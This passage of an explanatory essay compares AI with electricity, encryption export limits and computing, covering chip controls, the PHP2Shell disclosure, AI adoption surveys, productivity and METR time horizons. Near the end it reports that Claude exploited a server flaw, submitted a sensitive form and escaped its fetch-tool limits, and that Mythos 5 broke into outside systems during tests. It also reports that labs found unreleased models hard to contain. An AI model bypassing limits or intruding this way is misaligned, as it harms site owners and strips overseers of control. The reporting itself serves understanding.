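Export limits on encryption failed for a different reason from the limits on computers. Programmers abroad could write their own strong encryption using published methods, without an American factory or scarce parts. The encryption program PGP spread over the internet in 1991, and its supporters later exported the code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers overseas scanned. American companies needed strong encryption to take payments online and feared losing customers to foreign rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how they and privacy groups lobbied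 Congress for looser rules.

The limits did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, which may have helped the NSA considerably. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring weak export keys, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

### Whether AI chip limits have the same weakness

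Any limit on AI chips faces the first of these problems, because as ordinary products improve, officials must either raise the threshold or restrict more and more of the market. The industry also makes the same argument, that foreign competitors will take whatever sales American companies lose.

Clustering is less of a threat to chip limits than it was in 2000. The fastest mass-market processor then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. If the ratings simply added up, about 20 of them would have matched the best clusters and fitted in one room. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. A country that could freely buy only chips a fifth as fast as the restricted ones would need 100,000 of them to match a cluster of 20,000, along with the power and the network to run them. A large state might manage this, but it would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. Because a single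 company makes most advanced AI chips, buyers also cannot easily switch suppliers, as buyers of ordinary processors could. As long as that concentration lasts, chip limits are stronger than the limits of the 1990s.

Limits on published weights would be about as weak as the limits on encryption, because the files cross borders as easily as PGP did. Weights that a developer keeps secret are better protected than an encryption method was, because a competent programmer could rebuild the method from a published paper, while rebuilding a frontier model takes a large amount of compute.

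### Disclosure, patches and standards

Engineers have been better at repairing flaws in computers than governments have been at restricting who may buy them. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and stays silent until the maker has a corrective patch. This gives most users a chance to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The practice took decades to develop. After a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses. Since 1999, a shared numbering system called CVE has helped people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

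Patching a flaw can reveal it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses, and many companies had to fix it at once. Moussouris, who helped bring the companies together, recalls in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that they designed patches that did not point straight to the flaw. Kaminsky also begged other researchers not to speculate in public. A security firm accidentally published the details 13 days later.

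An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas most software makers have to wait for customers to install an update.

Technical standards bodies also worked well, partly because a product that ignores a shared standard may not connect to anyone else's. In 1997, while its export limits were still in force, the US government invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard. Experts around the world tried to break the 15 candidates, and in 2000 the government chose a Belgian design now used almost everywhere. In 2006, after a less open process, the government approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. It withdrew that standard in 2014 after experts concluded that the generator probably contained a back door. Standards for AI safety may be harder to establish than these were, because a model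 that ignores them will still work with other products.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed that a program could corrupt its own data if it ran out of memory at exactly the wrong moment. At the time, nobody could show how an attacker would use this. Every possible fix had drawbacks, and a small team that decided by consensus kept starting and stopping work on the problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

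AI ended the uncertainty about the flaw. On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could use it to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, followed on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif's researchers worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that the repair changed about 200 files. The large web hosts received the repair early, and everyone involved kept quiet for ten weeks.

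The secrecy broke down two days before the planned release. On 20 October the CVE numbers began to circulate online, and Calif then posted a video of its attack by mistake. The PHP team brought the release forward to 21 October. A few hours before that release, the software company Chainguard published products containing the confidential patch. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had acted because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called Chainguard's publication a breach of the agreement and said it had found no working public attack.

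Someone had a head start, since Amazon traced attempts back to 17 October (Greig, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). But the wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack by 22 October, despite millions of attempts (Constantin, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, 2026). The security company CrowdSec counted 1,187 internet addresses that had made attempts in the first five days, with no sign of growth towards the end (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026).

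It is hard to say how much credit disclosure deserves. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks disclosure probably protected many servers, but that the world was also lucky because the flaws were difficult to exploit. CrowdSec likewise found that no public attack worked reliably on a standard installation. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the same leaks might have led to a much worse outcome. The alarm also caused disruption, since Japanese banks took services offline, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

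The case exposed two weaknesses in coordinated disclosure. First, secrecy protects users only if outsiders cannot quickly find the flaw themselves. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned a coming PHP bug, Chainguard's team found the same flaws that night with a frontier model. Second, Moussouris adds, every new finder is another person who must keep quiet. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 per cent with ten people and 64 per cent with fifty. AI adds finders, so long periods of secrecy will probably become harder to maintain, and makers will have less time to prepare a patch.

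The other weakness is a shortage of people to make repairs. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who do the day-to-day work. Between July and mid-October the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

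Another flaw in PHP became public two days after the October patches and went unfixed for about four weeks (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). In November the team repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Whittaker notes that large technology companies use PHP without paying their share of its upkeep. No group has had as much at stake in maintaining PHP as the fire insurers had in Merrill's laboratory.

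## How far and how deeply AI has spread

AI use is harder to count than, for example, the websites that run PHP. Two surveys from the winter of 2025–26 put the share of American firms using AI at 18 per cent and 78 per cent. Both could be accurate, because "using AI" covers very different things. An employee may have access to a chatbot and never open it, or may ask it a question once a month. A firm may use AI for only one job, such as writing advertisements. Redesigning the work itself is a much deeper change, and it gave factories much of their gain from electricity, but few AI surveys cover this.

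### Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes the best-known case that AI will change the economy slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean that AI's effects will be minor. They reject treating AI as a separate species and expect it to spread much as earlier technologies did.

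They distinguish invention and innovation from diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and states. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives an example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, which makes four stages in all, and gives each stage its own measure and speed limits:

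| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

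Reliability is still a problem. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led its capability index. In October, Epoch had found that frontier models reliably handled well-defined tasks but failed at the more open-ended parts of the work.

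Once a good product exists, people still have to learn what to do with it. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 per cent in a year. Institutions can be even slower to adapt. Air traffic control runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

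Another of their examples shows that some barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users had learned nothing new, so the obstacle was the product's design.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. Developers have already used most of what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises this view, each round of progress must wait until people have widely deployed the last one. The view looks wrong for mathematics and programming, where a model can practise on problems that a computer checks, without any customers.

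The rest of the theory predicts gradual economic effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Evidence about how AI is used can therefore test it, but a new breakthrough or a disappointing model can't. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) kept the theory with that exception. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) again named human and organisational change as the main constraint.

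### How often people use AI

Most Americans have used generative AI, but only a minority use it every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62 per cent used it at home or at work as of May 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of those users reported weekly use and about a quarter reported daily use, so about 16 per cent of the population used it daily.

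Other pollsters get different results. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots and 24 per cent used them daily. In the same month the pollster SSRS found that 52 per cent used one every week, which is more than Pew found using them at all. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports a rise to 65 per cent by May. Different samples and questions probably explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that even small changes to its own question wording, such as replacing "past week" with "past 7 days", may affect the answers.

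AI use also varies far more by age than by income or education, according to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Three-quarters of students use generative AI, compared with 12.5 per cent of retired and other inactive people.

Gallup asked 23,717 American employees in February 2026 how often they used AI in their jobs. Half used it at least occasionally, and 28 per cent used it daily or several times a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports that 13 per cent used it daily, and that 21 per cent used AI at all in mid-2023. However, Stanford's tracker includes a survey in which AI use at work fell.

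Even at work, people spend little time using AI. A survey of about 3,000 American employees found that they used it for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 per cent of a 40-hour week.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Firm surveys from 2025 and early 2026 put the share of firms using AI at anywhere from 18 to 88 per cent. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a supplement to the US Census Bureau's regular business survey. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarises a survey in which three central banks and an Australian university asked firms in four countries the same questions. The OECD publishes figures for its members, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports the highest figure, 88 per cent.

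| Source | Period | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Nationally representative US firms | 18% (32% weighted by employment) |
| OECD | 2025 | Firms in member countries with data | 20.2% |
| NBER | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% (US 78%) |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Surveyed organisations | 88% |

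Weighting firms by employment makes a large difference, because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. The OECD found that 52 per cent of large firms used AI, compared with 17.4 per cent of small ones. In a hypothetical economy with those rates, 980 small firms of 10 workers each and 20 large firms of 500 each, about 18 per cent of firms would use AI, but they would employ about 35 per cent of workers. The Census figures of 18 and 32 per cent show the same pattern.

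Estimates of adoption also depend on what the survey asks. The Census figure of 18 per cent counts firms that use AI in at least one business function, such as marketing. When the same supplement asked whether workers used AI for their tasks, 23 per cent of firms said yes, or 41 per cent weighted by employment. Some of these firms had not adopted AI themselves. The executive survey counted any current use of AI technology, so a company could qualify even if only a few of its staff used a chatbot to draft letters.

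Even after allowing for weighting and wording, the Census figure is far below the 78 per cent that executives reported for the United States. The executive survey was also meant to be representative, but it may have over-represented larger firms or firms whose managers were more interested in AI. The Census figure is the better guide to the share of all businesses using AI, but the share of workers whose employer has some contact with AI is probably well above 18 per cent.

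The Census supplement also has the best data on how deeply firms use AI. Among firms that had adopted it, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and information technology. Among firms whose workers used it for particular tasks, 65 per cent reported three or fewer, chiefly writing, analysing documents and looking things up. Only 2 per cent had cut jobs because of AI. Use reached 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

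The share of firms using AI is still growing. The OECD put it at 8.7 per cent in 2023 and 14.2 per cent in 2024, and growth in 2025 was strongest in industries that had lagged, such as hotels, restaurants and construction. But executives in the later, seven-country round of the same survey, from May to July 2026, expected only a modest further rise. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reports that, on balance, 4 per cent of firms expected to start using AI within three years. If the executives are right, most further change will have to come from firms that already use AI.

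### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Individuals have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology. *After the ChatGPT Moment* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households and the telephone about six. If ChatGPT had followed the trend across household technologies, it would have reached 10 per cent of Americans in about eight years and 30 per cent in ten and a half. Epoch AI estimates that weekly use reached 10 per cent in just under two years and 30 per cent in about two and a half.

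Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But its ranking of countries puts the United States 24th, at 28.3 per cent, so the two figures are probably based on different measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute a popular version of the argument, a chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. They object that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with services that began by invitation or subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. But growth later sped up, and by Epoch AI's figures ChatGPT had 350 million users in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025, so curiosity alone can't explain its growth.

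A better objection is that the curves measure different things. To get electricity, a household needed a line from the street, wiring and something to plug in. A chatbot reaches people through phones and connections they already have, so the internet accounts for part of its speed. The historical figures for motors and computers are shares of horsepower and capital, so they also reflect how much firms relied on these technologies. Most AI surveys count a firm as a user even if it relies on AI very little.

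The nearest AI equivalent to the share of horsepower may be the share of working hours spent using AI. For American employees that share is 4.5 per cent, close to the share of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899, some 16 years after they first drove machinery. AI reached this level about three years after ChatGPT appeared, or about five years after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The comparison is loose, because horsepower measures the work motors could do, while an hour with a chatbot may produce nothing of value. Even so, AI seems to have spread faster than electric motors by a measure that takes some account of depth.

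### The falling cost of running models

Falling prices help explain the speed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their comparison, this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing power, and 54 times as fast as the fall in the price of electricity in the century to 1973.

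In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance appears, at 75-fold a year, but the decline slows to under fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it.

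Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on another. It also cites earlier work by Epoch AI, with estimates ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may reflect a subsidy that could end.

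When models become cheaper, the cost of a finished piece of work falls by a smaller proportion. If a task costs $3 in model fees and $27 in the time of the person who sets it up and checks it, a 13-fold fall in fees reduces the total from $30 to about $27.20, or by 9 per cent. Early electric factories likewise gained little from their savings on coal. Larger savings would require a way of working that needs less checking, which depends on how reliable the models are.

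### AI and measured productivity

Studies of particular tasks find substantial productivity gains. Stanford HAI reports gains of 14 to 15 per cent in customer support, 26 per cent in software development and 50 per cent in marketing output, with smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. But in the four-country survey, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 per cent, though executives expected 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

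These findings are consistent once hours of use are taken into account. Narayanan's slides put AI use at 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and its effect on productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25 per cent productivity gain in the hours when people use it. With the more recent figure of 4.5 per cent of hours, the same method gives a gain of about 1.1 points. A gain this small is hard to detect in national statistics.

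American output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 per cent after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Growth has picked up recently, and Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, puts it at 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. He guessed in an interview with 冯 (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026) that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. Total growth at that rate comes to more than 14 per cent, so AI's share would be about a thirtieth.

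Other economists disagree in both directions. A Stanford economist believes productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to benefit from earlier investments (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using workers and equipment more efficiently, and that this efficiency had fallen in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attributes the pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI.

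The optimists' argument relies on a "J-curve", in which productivity dips before it rises. A firm pays staff to work out how to use AI before it gets any extra output. Furman thinks some firms are at this stage, most have not seriously begun, and perhaps 10 per cent already have large gains. That is plausible, but a technology that never produced enough gains to justify the effort would cause the same dip. The difference will show only when the firms in the dip either become more productive or give up.

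Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. These figures measure demand from building AI, so they would be much the same even if nobody had yet found a good use for it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI itself "debatable and not large".

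### Fast use and slower reorganisation

Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology. The evidence is strongest for continued improvement, since models are becoming more capable and much cheaper. AI is also pervasive in that people use it in nearly every industry, though most small firms still do not use it.

Of the marks of a general-purpose technology, innovation in the sectors that use AI is the least certain. Carollo and colleagues cite coding assistants, search tools and new chips, but these come largely from the technology industry. The evidence from other sectors is weaker. In almost every business function, fewer than 10 per cent of organisations used AI agents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms which used AI more broadly performed better, though this may be because successful firms had more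 money to try it. They also found that deploying AI in business functions and investing in operations were associated with falling employment, but workers' own use of AI was not, after controlling for those two factors. This suggests that bigger changes begin when a firm alters how it operates.

The evidence therefore suggests that people have started using AI quickly, while organisations have been slower to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how quickly people would take AI up, but so far they have been right that organisations would change slowly. In November 2026, economists advising Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, similarly described AI use as "wide but shallow" and thought firms would set the pace of adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

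The gap between using AI and reorganising work around it matters for safety as well as growth. Narayanan and Kapoor find slow diffusion reassuring because AI's benefits and risks both arise when people deploy it, which gives institutions time to respond. But fraud and some other harms require only access to a model, so they can spread as quickly as use does, while many of the benefits come only after organisations change how they work.

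## Where electricity and computing also mislead

Electricity and computing are fairly good guides to how slowly organisations will adapt to AI, but poorer guides to its dangers, because both mostly do what people set them up to do. A motor turns when current reaches it, and an ordinary program carries out its programmer's instructions, including any mistakes in them. If something blocks an AI agent's first approach, the agent may try another, even one that nobody planned for.

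### How much the label settles

Economists don't agree on which technologies count as general-purpose. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, describes a split between scholars who accept only two or three since the industrial revolution and others who list many more. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful at all. The cotton gin had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect.

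Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. To pass, a technology must develop together with others that support it, make further inventions possible, help to transform the economy and society, have no close substitute, have a wide range of applications, and start out crude. Bekar and colleagues drop Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's idea of a single generic function, partly because people argue over what the function is. The first steam engines, for example, produced back-and-forth motion, not rotary motion, and their real contribution may have been power that a factory could use anywhere.

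They concede that whether a technology counts as general-purpose is a matter of degree. The computer clearly didn't qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but there is no agreed date when it began to. They also find that only the early theories implied an inevitable productivity slowdown or surge, so other general-purpose technologies need not follow even electricity's timetable.

AI probably meets most of the six criteria for a general-purpose technology, but so do the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. None of the criteria concerns harm. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology is therefore little help in setting safety policy, which has to start from what AI in particular can do.

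### Actions that nobody intended

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

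More serious incidents had come to light in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later altered the record of one test to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway.

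The open connection was an ordinary human mistake, like a badly insulated wire. A bad wire endangers only whoever touches it, and when Merrill's engineers set fire to roofing, the fire stayed in the laboratory. The models, however, got into systems outside the test on their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply, in the journalist Derek Thompson's account, that an early period of safety chaos is normal for a technology, as it was for American meatpacking and coal mining before regulation caught up. Anthropic's own assessment of the earlier incidents gives them some support. The models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, never hid what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thinks similar incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Simple restrictions also help, since a model with no web access cannot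 submit a form.

Those restrictions are easier to apply in a laboratory than in a business, because customers buy agents to act on real websites. The milder problems of October appeared both in Anthropic's tests and in its internal use.

Even rare lapses add up when one model does so much work. Suppose a clerk does ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, for forty years, and oversteps the instructions once in a million tasks. The clerk has about a 10 per cent chance of overstepping even once in that time. A model with the same rate and 50 million tasks a day would overstep about 50 times a day. The normal-technology reply therefore works best while people limit what agents can reach and check what the agents do, and it gets weaker as businesses give agents more access.

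### METR's measure of progress

AI is also starting to do some of the work of improving AI. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, as Bekar and colleagues note, so this isn't entirely new. The important question is how much of the work the technology can do, and the best-known evidence on that comes from the evaluation group METR.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of their successful attempts gives the length of each task. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. If *t* is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

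*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "50 per cent time horizon", the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't tell us how long a model can work unsupervised, and models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

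A 27-hour horizon is less impressive if the user needs reliability. If *b* = 1, a value chosen here for illustration, a model with this horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The fitted curve also hides a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

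The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In March, METR (2026) thought that its choice of tasks alone could make a horizon estimate too high or too low by a factor of two. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

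The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found using results from 228 tasks and 26 models that difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

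The more serious doubt is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, whereas most jobs depend on knowing the project and the people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

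Some of the gap may come from the employees' requests, which can be vague or impossible, and some from error in Naam's benchmark figure, which is an estimate. But it is hard to attribute a gap of more than thirtyfold to these alone, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

METR has also begun to test judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own ratings sound less harsh, having moved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

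### Research and adoption by AI

METR also directly assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America describes the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress there. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though it left the main conclusions about risk intact. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

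Even a confirmed doubling would fit either view of AI. Suppose coding takes 60 per cent of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The work then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so the team goes about 2.2 times as fast. Instant coding would raise that only to 2.5, because the other 40 per cent of the work would take as long as before. To go much faster, the team would need AI to choose and interpret experiments too, and METR found it weaker in tests of that kind of judgement.

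Unlike an electric motor, AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. Electrifying a factory took builders, toolmakers and engineers. Much of the equivalent work for AI is writing software, converting records and instructing staff, and models can already do some of this. Small savings could matter a good deal. In the invented example above, a supplier and a hospital group each declined to invest $6 million, although investing together would have created $15 million of value. If AI cut the hospital group's cost by a sixth, to $5 million, the group would gain $2.5 million by investing after the supplier did, compared with $2 million by not investing. The supplier could then invest first and expect to gain $1.5 million, so the project would go ahead.

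Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that writing the software is the easy part. A model can write a hospital's new records system, but the hospital must still decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and doctors must trust it. This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can change their own methods without asking a regulator or persuading a customer.

### Dangerous abilities inside a general product

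A general AI model can give one user something far more dangerous than it gives another, because the skill that lets it repair a program also lets it break into one. An electric company could sell power to a whole city without worrying about such a difference between households.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped find them.

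Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with protections against misuse. When a user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers and the user sees a notice. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable still answered some requests about AI research, but Anthropic deliberately reduced its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that people using a tool should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't.

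These restrictions have no close parallel in nuclear control or electricity. Anthropic could sell a product to almost everyone while withholding some abilities, and could loosen or tighten the limits later without recalling anything. The choice between restricting a technology and spreading it is therefore less stark than either precedent suggests. But such limits depend on the company keeping the weights on its own servers, and open-weight models have been reaching similar abilities within months.

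Thompson also gives Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that contests between attack and defence are normal. Guns led to better armour, and computer viruses led to antivirus software. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first follows the same logic. The reply is less comforting about biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

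### A few companies with unreleased models

An AI developer can profit from a model it never sells by using it to write code and do research, whereas an electric company in 1890 earned nothing from a dynamo it kept in storage. One of the models in the July incidents was an internal research model. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

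This brings back part of the nuclear comparison. A few organisations hold the most dangerous systems in a few places, so a government that wanted to inspect them would know whom to approach. The systems can also do harm before anyone outside has used them. Secrecy is another similarity. Anthropic said its cuts to METR's assessment were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The Atomic Energy Act kept reactor and weapons research secret for a similar reason, but Congress passed that law, whereas Anthropic made the decision about its own evidence. A related worry is that the hidden limits in Fable 5 also help the company to stay ahead, if its own researchers work without them.

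The parallel is only partial. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, whereas leads in AI have lasted months. A thief can also use stolen model weights immediately, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider powerful monopolies normal, and governments eventually dealt with the railways, Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T. But those companies' power came mainly from what they sold, so customers could complain and officials could examine prices. An AI company's unreleased model has no outside customers. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept that this case needs more than these checks, because they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and want information about trends and safety incidents to reach people outside the companies quickly.

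### How one technology could create both kinds of danger

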